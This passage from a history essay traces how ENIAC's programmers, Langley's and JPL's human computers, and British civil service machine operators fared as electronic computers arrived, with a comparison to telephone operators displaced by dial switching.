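In the autumn of 1945, before ENIAC was fully working, the six began to program a trajectory. Bartik recalled that Wescoff and Lichterman agreed to calculate one by hand, doing every step exactly as ENIAC would, so the group could later check the machine against it.

To see how this finds a fault, suppose that a machine runs the simplified trajectory above and makes one mistake:

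| Seconds | Velocity by hand | Velocity by machine | Height by hand | Height by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 68 | 68 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 36 | **46** | 136 | 141 |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 156 | 171 |
| 4 | −28 | −18 | 144 | 169 |

The final height is 25 feet too large, which shows only that something went wrong. The intermediate values show where. The first disagreement is in the velocity at two seconds, so the fault must have occurred when the machine subtracted 32 from 68. It did every later step correctly, but with a wrong number.

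The operator could then run the problem again and stop just before that subtraction. ENIAC had a hand-held control for starting and stopping, a single-step mode and an adjustable clock, and neon lights on its panels showed the numbers in the accumulators. The operator could advance the machine one step at a time and watch for the wrong digit to appear, in this case the tens digit. ENIAC stored each digit in its own plug-in module of 23 tubes, so the operator would first try replacing the module for the tens digit. If that didn't help, the operator could check the unit that had sent the 32.

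This test could have missed an intermittent fault, which might not appear on the second run. Because Wescoff and Lichterman were to follow ENIAC's procedure exactly, their calculation would also have repeated any mistake in the planned method. To find such a mistake, somebody had to check the plan another way, for example against a trajectory the laboratory had already calculated by its usual method.

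The story depends on Bartik's memory. Wescoff doesn't mention the test trajectory in her own account, and Lichterman died before Fritz collected his material. Fritz let the contributors see each other's remarks, so Wescoff had a chance to object. But Bartik was not always accurate. Her memoir dates the start of ENIAC's first big job, a nuclear weapons calculation for the Los Alamos laboratory, to October 1945, although the machine's log book shows it began in December.

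There is better evidence that the practice was normal a few years later. McAllister described testing every branch of a program by writing out runs on paper, using the desk calculator that each programmer had. Haigh and Priestley also show a 1948 program listing by Klára von Neumann, who programmed nuclear simulations for ENIAC, with notes from a step-by-step "paper run". So whether or not Wescoff and Lichterman finished their trajectory, ENIAC's programmers did check the machine by doing small parts of its work themselves, which required them to be able to calculate without it.

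### Later careers

The Army moved ENIAC to Aberdeen in early 1947 and used it there until October 1955. None of the original six stayed for even half that time. The table draws mainly on Fritz, with a few details from Light.

| | Left ENIAC work | Reason | Later work in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlyn Wescoff | December 1946 | Marriage, just before the move | None recorded |
| Betty Snyder | 1947 | A job at J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly's computer company | Programming and software standards until 1983 |
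| Jean Bartik | Early 1948 | A job at the same company | Programming until 1951; an editor at Auerbach Publishers from 1967 |
| Frances Bilas | 1948 | Birth of her first child | No full-time work |
| Kathleen McNulty | Soon after the move | Marriage to Mauchly, who had designed ENIAC with Eckert | None recorded |
| Ruth Lichterman | About 1949 | Marriage | None recorded |

Snyder left for a better job and married three years later, contrary to a remark in Fritz's article that Lichterman left "like the others, to get married". Snyder had the longest career of the six. She wrote much of the software for the first UNIVAC, a commercial computer that Eckert and Mauchly's company built for the Census Bureau, and in 1952 she finished a program that generated other programs for sorting data. She later helped standardise the programming language Fortran.

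Bartik did not move to Aberdeen but kept working on ENIAC from Philadelphia. In March 1947 she became head of a small group at the Moore School that wrote programs for the Army. Haigh and Priestley think its members were probably the first people hired specifically to program. The school's director of research had hesitated over the contract because he feared that Bartik would become pregnant and leave nobody who knew how to program the machine. She assured him that she planned to work for several years.

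In Fritz's accounts, none of the six left because she couldn't do the new work or because the machine had made her unnecessary. But the laboratory lost most of their experience within two years of the move and had to train other people. Several of the replacements were also former human computers. Todd, whose supervisory job had ruled her out in 1945, joined ENIAC in 1951 and stayed at the laboratory until 1979.

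Marie Bierstein had a degree in French and Spanish and one year of college mathematics. She first calculated trajectories, then worked on the differential analyzer and later on ENIAC, taking university courses at Aberdeen to qualify for the job she was already doing. She left in 1954. When she returned in the mid-1960s to write programs for businesses, she found that her early experience "transferred easily" to the newer machines. Her case suggests that a programmer could keep useful skills through a break of about ten years, though we have only her own account of how easily they transferred.

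### The dispute over their role

Historians disagree about whether the six were programmers whom others treated as clerks, or skilled operators whom later writers have turned into programmers.

Light concludes that it would be hard to describe the change from computing to ENIAC as deskilling. The women had to understand both the mathematics and the machine, although the Army placed them in a "subprofessional" grade. The U.S. Army's account adds that they were told only men could get professional ratings, and that many of them eventually received these ratings in November 1946. The War Department's press releases about ENIAC left the women out. The New York Times reported that the machine had done a job that would have kept "100 trained men" busy for a year, although almost all the people who did such work were women. Light's conclusion is convincing for the six ENIAC programmers, but the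 Army had selected them for a harder job, and they were a small part of the workforce.

Haigh, Priestley and Rope agree that the work was highly skilled but object to calling the six women the "first programmers". At the end of 1943, about eighteen months before the Army chose the women, Burks drew detailed diagrams for running a trajectory on ENIAC. The diagrams are strong evidence on this point because they date from the time and do not depend on anyone's memory. The engineers also designed the master programmer to repeat a sequence, although some writers credit the women with discovering that it could. In the Communications of the ACM essay, Haigh and Priestley say that the Army hired the women as operators and that they spent most of their time with the machine operating it. They helped scientists plan set-ups because they knew how ENIAC worked.

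Who programmed the 1946 demonstration is harder to settle. Herman Goldstine wrote that he and Adele had prepared the problems, with some help on the simpler ones. Adele said in an affidavit for a court case that she did much of the programming at the Moore School. Bartik said that she and Snyder had programmed the trajectory, and Light accepts this. As there was more than one problem, both pairs could have done a substantial share. An extract from Kathy Kleiman's book *Proving Ground*, published by Engadget, supports the women's account and credits them with thousands of hours of work, including breaking the trajectory into steps. For the Los Alamos calculation, however, Bartik herself said that two visiting physicists did the programming, with help from the Goldstines and Mauchly, while the six women set switches and connected cables.

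Part of the disagreement comes from applying later job titles to 1945. By the mid-1950s, programmers usually wrote instructions at a desk, while operators ran the machine. The six did both jobs, so neither title alone describes their work. Doing both taught them enough about the problem and the hardware to trace a fault from one to the other.

A report from the time also records what some of them contributed after 1946. In spring 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested a way to run ENIAC from a list of numerical codes, so that it would not have to be rewired for each problem. The laboratory adopted the new system the following spring. Its report, Clippinger (1948), credits von Neumann, Bartik, Adele Goldstine, Arthur Gehring and Clippinger himself with working out the system, and lists McNulty, Snyder and Bilas among the other contributors.

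## Retraining at Langley and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 1947 to 1971

The Army lost most of ENIAC's first programmers within two years of moving the machine to Aberdeen. Langley, the aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, kept some of its human computers for thirty years, during which they went from using slide rules to writing programs or running experiments. Langley belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in October 1958.

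In 1935, Langley's first computing pool had five women, who took over calculations that engineers had been doing themselves. McLennan and Gainer report that there were 75 by 1942, and that by 1946 the department had trained about 400, who went to sections all over the laboratory. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and many had taught in high schools. Some worked in a central pool that took jobs from anyone, while others belonged to one wind tunnel or research division and worked with the same engineers for years.

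During the 1940s Langley also began to hire Black women with degrees. It put them in a segregated unit, the West Area Computers, where they did the same work as the white women. They first had to take a chemistry course at a local college. Miriam Mann had to take it even though she already had a chemistry degree.

### Pay and promotion

Like the Army's computers, Langley's were "subprofessionals". In the 1940s a junior computer earned $1,440 a year and a chief computer, five grades higher, earned $3,200. Men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers, a professional grade that paid $2,600. On these figures, a woman at the top of the computers' scale earned only $600 more than a junior engineer.

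The pay gap at any one time may have been smaller, because the figures could come from different years. Sheryll Powers's 1997 NASA monograph on women in flight research quotes the engineer Walter Williams, who remembered starting on $2,000 in 1940, and the computer Mary Hedgepeth, who started at Langley on $2,300 in 1948. Even the lower figure was good pay for a woman with a degree. Rowena Becker had earned $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina before she joined in 1942.

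The grade probably mattered more than the starting pay, because good work as a computer did not lead to an engineer's job. Joan Childs had an engineering degree but began as a computer at the NACA's flight-test station in California. She became an engineer only after Williams, who ran the station, found out about her degree and had her reclassified.

### The Bell machine

Langley acquired its first large automatic computer in 1947, from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Paul Ceruzzi's chapter *Number, Please* describes a machine made of more than 9,000 telephone relays, which are switches with moving parts, although McLennan and Gainer call it electronic. It weighed 10 tons, cost $500,000 and took 0.8 seconds to multiply two numbers. ENIAC could do about 240 multiplications in that time. Sara Bullock led a group of human computers who programmed the Bell machine with punched tape, mainly to solve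 equations for air flow near the speed of sound.

Bell's engineers had designed the machine to check its own arithmetic. It stored each decimal digit in seven relays, a group of two and a group of five, and exactly one relay in each group had to be on. If a speck of dust kept a relay from closing, its group would have none on, and the machine would stop. When no operator was there, it switched to a second processor and carried on with another problem. Richard Hamming, a Bell mathematician, said relays failed two to five times a day. Bullock's group therefore probably spent much less time hunting for hardware faults than ENIAC's programmers did. But the group still had to find mistakes in the program, which the relay check could not detect.

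For the next decade, some people at Langley programmed a machine while others calculated by hand. Ceruzzi dates the end of the Bell machine to 1958, the same year Langley closed the West Area unit.

### The end of the West Area unit

Floyd Thompson (1958), Langley's associate director, dissolved the unit in a memo on 5 May, five months before the NACA became NASA. The memo lists ten women and their new assignments. Nine went to research groups such as the Gas Dynamics Branch and the Supersonic Tunnels Branch. Only Dorothy Vaughan, who had led the unit since 1949, went to a computing branch.

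This does not fit well with NASA's *Dorothy Vaughan* (2016), a biography by Margot Lee Shetterly, who also wrote *Hidden Figures*. Shetterly writes that many of the unit's former members joined Vaughan in a new Analysis and Computation Division, which was racially integrated and worked with electronic computers. The memo and the biography could both be right if the women Shetterly describes had left the unit before 1958 or joined the division later. But the memo is better evidence for the ten women still in the unit when it closed. Most of them moved closer to the engineers rather than straight into programming, and may have continued calculating by hand.

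### When Vaughan learned FORTRAN

FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let people write a calculation in something close to ordinary algebra. A translating program then turned it into instructions for the machine. Take the simplified shell from the ENIAC example, which loses 32 feet per second of velocity every second. One second of its flight needs three lines:

```
VNEW = V - 32.0
H = H + (V + VNEW)/2.0
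V = VNEW
```

With a starting velocity of 100 and a height of 0, the first pass gives a velocity of 68 and a height of 84, and the second gives 36 and 136, as in the hand calculation. Anyone who had filled in such a sheet would have recognised the steps, but she would still have had to learn how to make the machine repeat them and when to make it stop.

Shetterly writes that Vaughan became an expert FORTRAN programmer and worked on the Scout launch vehicle. NASA's *Dorothy J. Vaughan*, a second biography, adds that she was in the division's Numerical Techniques Branch and retired in 1971. Neither biography records when she learned FORTRAN or mentions her teaching it to anyone.

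Popular retellings are more specific. The IT History Society says Vaughan taught herself and her staff FORTRAN in the early 1960s and later headed a programming section. EBSCO's *Dorothy Johnson Vaughan* dates her move into programming to 1961 and also says she taught others.

Vaughan almost certainly did not get the promotion, since Shetterly writes that she sought another management post at Langley and never got one. Whether she taught FORTRAN to her own staff is also doubtful, because she no longer ran the unit by the early 1960s. If she did teach people who worked for her, it must have been between FORTRAN's release in 1957 and May 1958.

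Vaughan may well have helped colleagues informally after that. Both retellings say she did, but they could come from the same earlier account, in which case their agreement adds little. The sources support only that she learned FORTRAN sometime between 1957 and 1971. The early 1960s are plausible because she would then have had time to become an expert.

While running the West Area unit, she had also worked with Bullock and another computer, Vera Huckel, on a handbook of algebraic methods for calculating machines. So she knew Bullock, who was in charge of programming the Bell machine, and had practice writing methods for others to follow.

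### Routes into engineering and flight research

Three other women who worked as computers at Langley took different routes.

| | Started as a computer | Next position | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothy Vaughan | 1943 | Computing branch, 1958 | 15 years, nine of them as head of the unit |
| Mary Jackson | 1951 | Engineer, 1958 | 7 years |
| Katherine Johnson | 1953 | Flight Research Division, 1953 | A few weeks |
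| Christine Darden | 1967 | Engineer, 1973 | 6 years |

Jackson had a degree in mathematics and physical science. After two years in the West Area unit, she went to work for Kazimierz Czarnecki, an engineer at a supersonic wind tunnel. According to NASA's *Mary W. Jackson*, he let her conduct experiments as well as calculate, and encouraged her to train as an engineer. To do so, she had to take graduate-level mathematics and physics classes after work. The University of Virginia ran the classes in a segregated high school, and she needed the city's permission to sit in the same classroom as her white colleagues. She published her first report in the year she became an engineer, and had written or co-written 12 by 1975. In 1979, seeing that Langley rarely promoted professional women beyond a certain level, she took a lower grade to work on equal opportunity.

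Johnson moved almost at once to a division that studied aircraft in flight. From 1958 she worked on human spaceflight, including the orbit calculations that John Glenn asked her to check.

Darden arrived twenty years after the Bell machine, with a master's degree in applied mathematics. By then, "computer" could mean a person who wrote programs. Quanta Magazine's *The NASA Engineer Who's a Mathematician at Heart* describes her first job as slow calculation by hand. McLennan and Gainer say that she had studied programming in college and did both programming and hand calculation. NASA's *Standing on the Shoulders of a Computer* also mentions both, so Quanta's description is probably incomplete.

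Darden noticed that the equations resembled ones from her graduate course. She asked a director why men with the same qualifications went into engineering while women went into computing pools. He replied, "Nobody ever asked that question before" (Princeton University, 2019). A few weeks later she joined an engineering team. McLennan and Gainer say she had waited five years, NASA says eight, and the Library of Virginia says six and gives the only exact date, 1973. As an engineer, Darden wrote a computer program for designing supersonic aircraft with quieter sonic booms.

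Jackson and Johnson left the pool for jobs where calculating was part of studying a problem. No machine had made their old jobs unnecessary when they moved, though their careers are sometimes told as stories of adapting to electronic computers. Darden was already programming, and moved because she wanted to do research. Of the four, only Vaughan clearly changed from calculating by hand to programming as her main job.

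### The Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California built the first American satellite and later many of NASA's planetary probes. Its human computers, most of them women, calculated a spacecraft's planned path and, during flight, its position. Ota Lutz of the laboratory (2016) explains that the spacecraft sent back streams of numbers, which the computers used in formulas to find its position and compare it with the planned path.

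Here the computing group took on the programming itself. In the popular history *Human Computers*, Holland (2016) says that most of the male engineers and scientists in the 1950s distrusted the new IBM machines and dismissed programming as women's work, so they left the machines and the programming to the women. Holland is not always reliable, and dates Vaughan's promotion at Langley two years too late, but Lutz also writes that the women became some of NASA's first programmers. Lutz adds that the early machines were much less reliable and efficient than people. The claim about reliability is plausible, but the one about efficiency can only have been true of short jobs, because ENIAC was already over a thousand times faster than a person in 1946.

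The Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave at least some of the women formal training. Janez Lawson, a chemical engineering graduate, answered an advertisement for computers that said "no degree necessary", which she took to mean that women could apply. The laboratory hired her in 1953 and later sent her and one other person to an IBM school to learn to operate and program IBM's machines. She eventually worked as a chemical engineer.

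Helen Ling, who supervised the group in the 1960s, hired women without engineering degrees and encouraged them to go to night school. There was no maternity leave, so she rehired women who had left to give birth. Barbara Paulson, who had plotted the first satellite's path by hand in January 1958, came back this way in 1961. Ling later wrote software for several spacecraft, according to *Helen Ling*, a profile from the Association for Women in Science.

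NASA's *Helen Ling, Changemaker* says that many of the women in Ling's group became computer scientists and engineers, but gives no number. The laboratory hired Sue Finley in 1958 to calculate trajectories, and she was still there nearly sixty years later as a software tester and engineer.

Sources disagree about how much mathematics these women knew when they started. PBS describes everyone in the 1960s group as a highly trained mathematician. Lutz says that some had mathematics degrees and others were simply very good at it. Lutz's account fits better with Ling's hiring and the wording of Lawson's advertisement.

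### The flight-test station at Muroc

Childs's station, at Muroc in the Mojave Desert, later became NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center. Langley sent its first two computers there in December 1946 and managed the station until 1954. The station is useful for comparison because Powers, an engineer who worked there from 1963, traced what happened to the computers who never became famous.

Instruments in the aircraft recorded pressures as lines on film, and a computer at Muroc spent much of the day reading that film. She measured the distance between a data line and a reference line with a scale marked in fiftieths of an inch. Then she looked up the corresponding pressure on a calibration curve and used it to calculate quantities such as the aircraft's speed.

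Knowing some physics helped computers check their work. On the film from the first supersonic flight, in October 1947, two of the pressure lines jump when a shock wave passes the measuring holes on the aircraft's nose. The shock does not change the sum of the two pressures, so if one rises by 40 units, the other must fall by 40. A computer who got a fall of 35 would know that she had made a mistake somewhere, but if she didn't know what the lines stood for, 35 would look as reasonable as 40.

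At first the computers had ample opportunity to learn this, because they worked in the same rooms as the engineers. An organisation chart from 1948 shows several of them assigned to particular aircraft. Powers identified 29 women who worked as computers there between 1946 and 1954, 14 of whom co-wrote technical reports. As the station grew, the computers became a separate service group, and in 1954 they moved with everyone else into a larger building where they no longer sat near the engineers. Most of the new recruits were local and had no degree, and their work became more routine. None of the computers who started after 1952 co-wrote a report.

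When digital computers arrived in the early to mid-1960s, the station hired new people with degrees to program them. Some of the new programmers were women, but they were not former human computers. By the late 1960s aircraft were recording data on magnetic tape, so there was little film left to read, and the remaining human computers ran programs that other people had written.

Mary Little, who had a mathematics degree, became head of the programming and data processing branch. Roxanah Yancey, Katharine Armistead and Betty Love became engineers. The others eventually quit, retired or moved to other jobs.

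### What helped

Mathematical education clearly helped people enter these jobs. Langley looked for it when hiring computers, and Muroc at first required its programmers to have a degree. *The History of Women in NASA* (Fries 1988), a talk by a NASA historian, calls mathematics the best way for women to enter a technical career at the agency, "though for many it wasn't much of a career". Since most of Langley's computers had degrees, having one doesn't explain why some advanced and others did not. At Muroc, Love had no degree and moved into engineering fairly easily, while Armistead, who had a degree in education, struggled to get promoted. Powers suggests that Armistead may have lacked a strong mentor.

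There is better evidence that working closely with engineers helped computers advance. Jackson got her training through Czarnecki, and joint reports at Muroc became rare once the computers had a separate office. In Powers's earlier paper, *A Biased Historical Perspective of Women in the Engineering Field at Dryden*, the four women who moved up are also the only four who still worked closely with engineers in the early 1960s. But Powers may describe them that way because they were already moving into engineering jobs. The station also started hiring computers without degrees at about the time it separated the computers from the engineers, and more male engineering graduates became available after the war. Any of these changes could have reduced the computers' chances of advancing.

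Working with the engineers could also count against someone. Harriet DeVries Smith spent a summer with Muroc's computers as a student and returned as a qualified engineer. For a year or two, some of the men had trouble accepting her as an engineer, and one wanted her to keep doing a computer's work.

The long overlap between hand and machine calculation probably helped too, but this is an inference, since none of the women describes it as the reason she managed the change. Langley had programmers in 1947 and was still hiring human computers in 1967, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory plotted its first satellite by hand when it already had IBM machines. That gave people years to take evening classes, learn from colleagues and compare the machine's answers with their own. However, Muroc's human computers also had several years between the arrival of digital machines and the end of film reading,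 and most of them did not become programmers.

Langley and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory also made it easier for women to stay. Langley employed married women and mothers even after the wartime labour shortage ended, which McLennan and Gainer take as a sign that it valued trained computers. In December 1943 two nurses opened a nursery in a nearby house for the laboratory's working mothers, offering care day and night. Employers are presumably more willing to train people they expect to stay, but the sources give much better evidence of women staying than of any decision to retrain them.

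These sources also document mainly the women who stayed. McLennan and Gainer draw on an unpublished manuscript in Beverly Golemba's papers, from about 1994, that uses interviews with 13 women, including Vaughan, Jackson and Huckel. Nobody seems to have traced the careers of the roughly 400 women Langley had trained by 1946, so the share who became programmers or engineers is unknown.

Even a computer who stayed and learned to program could lose some of her responsibilities. While Vaughan ran the West Area unit, engineers asked her to recommend computers for particular projects and often wanted her to do the hardest calculations herself. In her last thirteen years at Langley, she could still do difficult calculations, now in FORTRAN, but she no longer chose people for the work.

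## The computers who were not retrained

Nobody has traced most of the women who worked as computers at Langley, and the record is no better elsewhere. No employer seems to have counted how many of its human computers learned to program. The closest thing to a count comes from the Army's wartime computers and the Mathematical Tables Project.

| Group | People | Total | Share | Source of the total |
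|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army computers chosen for ENIAC in 1945 | 6 | nearly 200 women | 3% | Light |
| Tables Project staff who moved to Washington in 1948 | about 25 | about 450 at the peak | 6% | NIST |

The Army had six jobs to fill on ENIAC. The six people it chose were 3 per cent of the 200 women the laboratory recruited during the war, by Light's count, or 7 per cent of the about 83 people in the Philadelphia unit they came from, depending on which total is used. Neither percentage measures how many could have been retrained, because there would still have been only six jobs if all 200 women could have learned the work. Both also leave out the former computers whom the laboratory later trained for ENIAC, including Lila Todd and Marie Bierstein. Nobody knows how many were trained in all.

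Some of the 200 were soldiers. Light reports that from August 1943, two groups of about thirty women each from the Women's Army Corps alternated monthly between computing and classes at the University of Pennsylvania for eight months. The classes ran forty hours a week and covered elementary algebra through simple differential equations. The student newspaper called this the equivalent of a college mathematics major, which seems exaggerated because each group had only about four months of classes. These women had more formal training than many of the civilians, but all six ENIAC operators were civilians.

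Many of the others had taken war jobs they did not expect to last. Light notes a widespread belief that employers would dismiss women once male veterans came home. If a computer left in 1946 to marry or teach school, her departure is not evidence of whether she could have learned to program.

The Tables Project's percentage has a different problem, which is that most of the 450 had probably left years before the move to Washington. The relief agency that paid for the project ended its support in early 1943, and the staff shrank. Moving was also not the same as retraining, since someone could go to Washington and keep doing much the same work, or stay in New York and learn to program for another employer.

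### The end of the Tables Project

After 1943 the project's director, Arnold Lowan, kept a smaller office going with paid war work, and the Navy funded it for a time after the war. By then it was the Computation Laboratory of the Washington-based National Bureau of Standards. The bureau's report on the second half of 1947 (National Bureau of Standards, 1947) records a decision to move the laboratory out of New York the following autumn and to start a small computing group in the Washington area at once, using IBM machines at the University of Maryland. The university had ordered the machines for a wind tunnel that was still months from completion.

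The staff had some chance to object. According to the National Bureau of Standards (1948), the council that oversaw its mathematical work held an open discussion of the move on 18 May 1948, and the laboratory's chief and several of his staff spoke. The council then met in private and agreed to pay for computing in Washington, but left the Bureau's administrators to find money for New York.

The project's leaders mostly found good positions. Gertrude Blanch went to Los Angeles to run the computing office of the Bureau's new Institute for Numerical Analysis. Lowan returned to Yeshiva University, where he had taught. Ida Rhodes stayed with the Bureau, where she worked on programming electronic computers and later on translating Russian by machine. Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun also stayed, and edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, published in 1964.

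Political suspicion, not machines, nearly ended Blanch's career. Grier writes in his MAA essay that the government repeatedly refused her a security clearance because she knew too many people of questionable background. It then investigated her for communist sympathies. She told the investigators that she most wanted to own her own home, which was not a communist ambition. After they dismissed the charges, she joined an Air Force laboratory in Ohio and worked on the mathematics of supersonic air flow.

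All five had planned or supervised calculations, or knew enough mathematics to do so. John von Neumann argued at the time that the project's mathematical staff had important skills and would be hard to replace. In Grier's account, no one made a similar case for the clerks. One member of the National Academy of Sciences reasoned that mathematicians are successful people, that the poor are not, and that the poor therefore cannot be scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships for about thirty students.

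Most of the clerks were high school graduates who needed work, and many of them had only done addition. Addition was the easiest part of the job to mechanize, and it did little to prepare them for programming. Some learned more at the lunchtime seminars. There seems to be no record of what became of the rest, but most of them probably did not leave because of electronic computers, because ENIAC did not exist yet in early 1943 and the war had made other jobs plentiful.

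### The British civil service

The British government ran short of programmers while it employed women who already knew how to program. The historian Mar Hicks (2009) describes this in *Compiling Inequalities*, a study of government computing from 1940 to 1979. The women belonged to the civil service's "machine grades", a class of about 25,000 people who ran its tabulating and calculating machines. Because these machines did the arithmetic, the women were not human computers in the strict sense, but they had the most relevant experience when electronic computers arrived.

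Their grade kept their pay low. In 1955 the government began to phase in equal pay for men and women with the same job title. As Hicks explains in *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, so few men worked in the machine grades that the Treasury treated the women's wage as the market rate and left those grades out of equal pay. People began to call them the "excluded grades".

The best-documented case comes from a government computing centre, the Combined Tabulating Installation. In 1959 its managers decided that programming should be a job for executive officers, who were middle managers, but none of the available officers could program. The centre's minutes record that the first was "new and inexperienced" and that the second was also expected to need long training. Meanwhile a senior machine operator, who had "a good brain and a special flair for this type of work", would write and test the programs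 and help the newcomers. After about nine months an executive officer would take over, and she would become his assistant. Yet according to the formal report on the new arrangements, none of the centre's machine operators were of high enough calibre to program.

The April and May 1959 minutes that Hicks quotes show what the managers planned. In later accounts, Hicks writes that they carried out the plan, and that by the end of the year the woman's trainees were managers and she was working under them.

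The policy soon ran into trouble because executive officers feared that programming was a "backwater" that would stall their careers, and they disliked the shift work. By 1964 and 1965 the shortage of programmers was acute. When a first call for trainees drew few applicants, the government issued another that explained what a programmer did and promised that anyone who failed as one could have their old job back. It also lowered the minimum age for promotion to the executive class from 28 to 25 and stopped requiring an advanced school qualification in mathematics. The notices now described the jobs as suitable for women, but women made up only 8 per cent of the executive class. Officials discussed making senior machine operators eligible for promotion to the executive class, when they could simply have trained them as programmers in their existing grade.

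Training men did not solve the problem, because most of them left within a year for better jobs outside computing, according to Hicks. Herman Goldstine told Light that the men he had employed as programmers in the United States mostly wanted doctorates in mathematics or physics and found hands-on work distasteful. Meanwhile, the British government went from 45 computers for administrative work in 1965 to about a hundred by 1968.

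Stephanie Shirley's company, Freelance Programmers, is good evidence that capable women were available. She left the civil service after managers passed her over for promotion several times, and founded the company in 1962. She hired women who had left the industry, often to raise children, and let them work from home. They wrote the software for Concorde's flight recorder with pencil and paper and tested it on rented machines. The government and large British companies became her customers, and she always had several applicants for each job. Many of these applicants may never have worked in the machine grades, but they show that employers were overlooking people who could do the work, which can leave a country short of a skill its people still have.

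Hicks also argues that the labour shortage helped to destroy the British computer industry. To get by with fewer programmers, the government wanted to centralise its work on a few very large computers. It pushed the remaining manufacturers to merge into one company, International Computers Limited, to build them. By the time the machines arrived in the mid-1970s, customers wanted smaller ones.

The claim that discrimination caused Britain's decline in computing is less secure. Hicks's own dissertation also lists American competition, weak exports and a misjudgement of what the public sector needed as causes. The Computer History Museum's *Women, Gender, Sexuality, and Computing History* is cautious about the book based on the dissertation, calling the waste of women's skills a contributing factor, "if not the single cause". Hicks also says that American employers were no less sexist, and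 that the United States escaped the same decline because it was richer and had more workers. If so, discrimination alone cannot explain what happened in Britain. There is much stronger evidence that discrimination worsened the programmer shortage, because officials complained of the shortage at the time while already employing experienced women.

### A measured comparison

Telephone operators are one of the few occupations for which economists have measured what happened to the people a machine replaced. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Between 1920 and 1940, the American telephone company AT&T installed dial telephones and mechanical switches in more than half of its network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dial at different times. For example, Lawrence and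 Lowell are similar Massachusetts towns ten miles apart, but Lawrence switched in 1924 and Lowell in 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross began with every woman whom the 1920 or 1930 census listed as a telephone operator in a city of up to 100,000 people, and looked for her in the next census. Most women changed their names when they married, which made them hard to trace, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists and descendants had put online. They also matched operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood.

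In cities that kept manual switching, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be telephone operators ten years later, compared with 16 points in cities that changed to dial. The difference, 8 points, is the estimated effect of the change to dial. The same method gives the other figures in this table, all in percentage points.

| Ten years later | All operators | Aged 26 or over at the start |
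|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8.1 | −12.0 |
| In another job in the telephone industry | +1.0 | +2.3 |
| Working at all | −3.6 | −7.5 |

Few of the displaced women moved to another job in the industry, and the older ones were the most likely to stop working. Those still working were about 10 percentage points more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation than before. Feigenbaum and Gross did not have the women's own wages, so they estimated pay from the typical 1940 earnings of women in each occupation. On that measure, the switch to dial reduced the pay of the operators' later occupations by 5 to 6 per cent.

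These effects are averages over many women who lost little and some who lost a career, which may be why they look small for a machine that eliminated most local operators' jobs. Turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year, and most operators would have left within a decade anyway. A 1933 government survey covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices, factories and restaurants. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a while and earned less than before, although the Depression must have made matters worse.

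Younger women did better. After a city switched to dial, the number of operators among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 per cent, but their overall employment rate hardly changed. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Their occupations paid about 1 per cent less on average. The estimated change in their employment rate is a gain of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs came to only 0.66 points, so the data fit full replacement of those jobs best but do not rule out a substantial loss.

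Human computers probably had better prospects than these operators. Dial switching created new work mainly for maintenance technicians, who were usually men, but electronic computers created programming jobs, where a human computer's experience of breaking a calculation into steps was useful. Many human computers also had degrees. At Langley, hand and machine calculation overlapped for years, while a telephone exchange switched over in a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation. The Tables Project clerks who did addition were in a position closer to the operators', because their skill was narrow and the machine did exactly what they did.

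The telephone study also measures jobs and pay, not skill, but one finding is relevant to how people acquire skill. After automating local calls, telephone companies still needed operators for long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. This work was harder than connecting local calls, so they preferred experienced women. Young white, American-born women made up over two thirds of the industry's operators in 1920 and only 28 per cent in 1940. The companies had automated much of the work on which beginners used to learn, and for a time they could rely on women who had learned before automation. Feigenbaum and Gross do not examine whether experienced operators later became harder to find.

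### Who left a record

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members who are still visible at the end, and it can be very large. Suppose 10 of 100 human computers became programmers, and a historian can trace 8 of those 10 but only 5 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 13 people in the historian's files became programmers, a success rate of 62 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent.

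The record of human computers is incomplete. Fritz collected recollections from women who had worked on ENIAC, so his article could not include anyone who computed trajectories in Philadelphia but never worked on the machine. The later careers of the Tables Project's small mathematical staff are easier to follow than those of its 450 clerks. In Britain, Hicks found that few people had thought the names of the women who ran the early computers worth recording. Many of the women themselves felt their stories were not worth telling.

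High turnover also makes displaced workers harder to see. In 1958 British officials expected computers to eliminate between 5,000 and 10,000 civil service jobs within five to ten years. They concentrated the cuts in the machine grades, where so many women left each year anyway that the losses were hardly visible, according to Hicks. Personnel files would list these women only as having resigned.

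Missing records can also hide women who did move into programming. In 1958 a British manufacturer sent an operator named Andrina Wood abroad to demonstrate its new electronic computer and supervise the training of local staff in Australia. According to Hicks in *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, the company magazine mentioned almost as an afterthought that she had written all the programs herself. Women with the title of operator usually did some programming, so a count based on job titles would miss many who had made the change.

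The remedy is to start with a complete list of people from before the machine arrived and follow all of them forward, as Feigenbaum and Gross did. They could trace only about 17 per cent of the 1920 operators to the next census. But women in cities that switched to dial were no easier or harder to trace than the others, and the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of women their method tended to miss. A historian with a payroll from the Tables Project or the Philadelphia unit could try this with the 1950 census, which has been public since 2022. The census would show what jobs the former computers held, but not whether they could still check a table.

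## Checking electronic computers, 1946 to 1994

The best evidence on whether people could still check a calculation once machines did most of the arithmetic comes from first-hand accounts by people who made such checks. The most famous example is Katherine Johnson's check of John Glenn's orbit. In September 1960, about 17 months before Glenn's flight, she and a colleague at Langley published a report in which they used a machine to check the human method.

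### The 1960 satellite report

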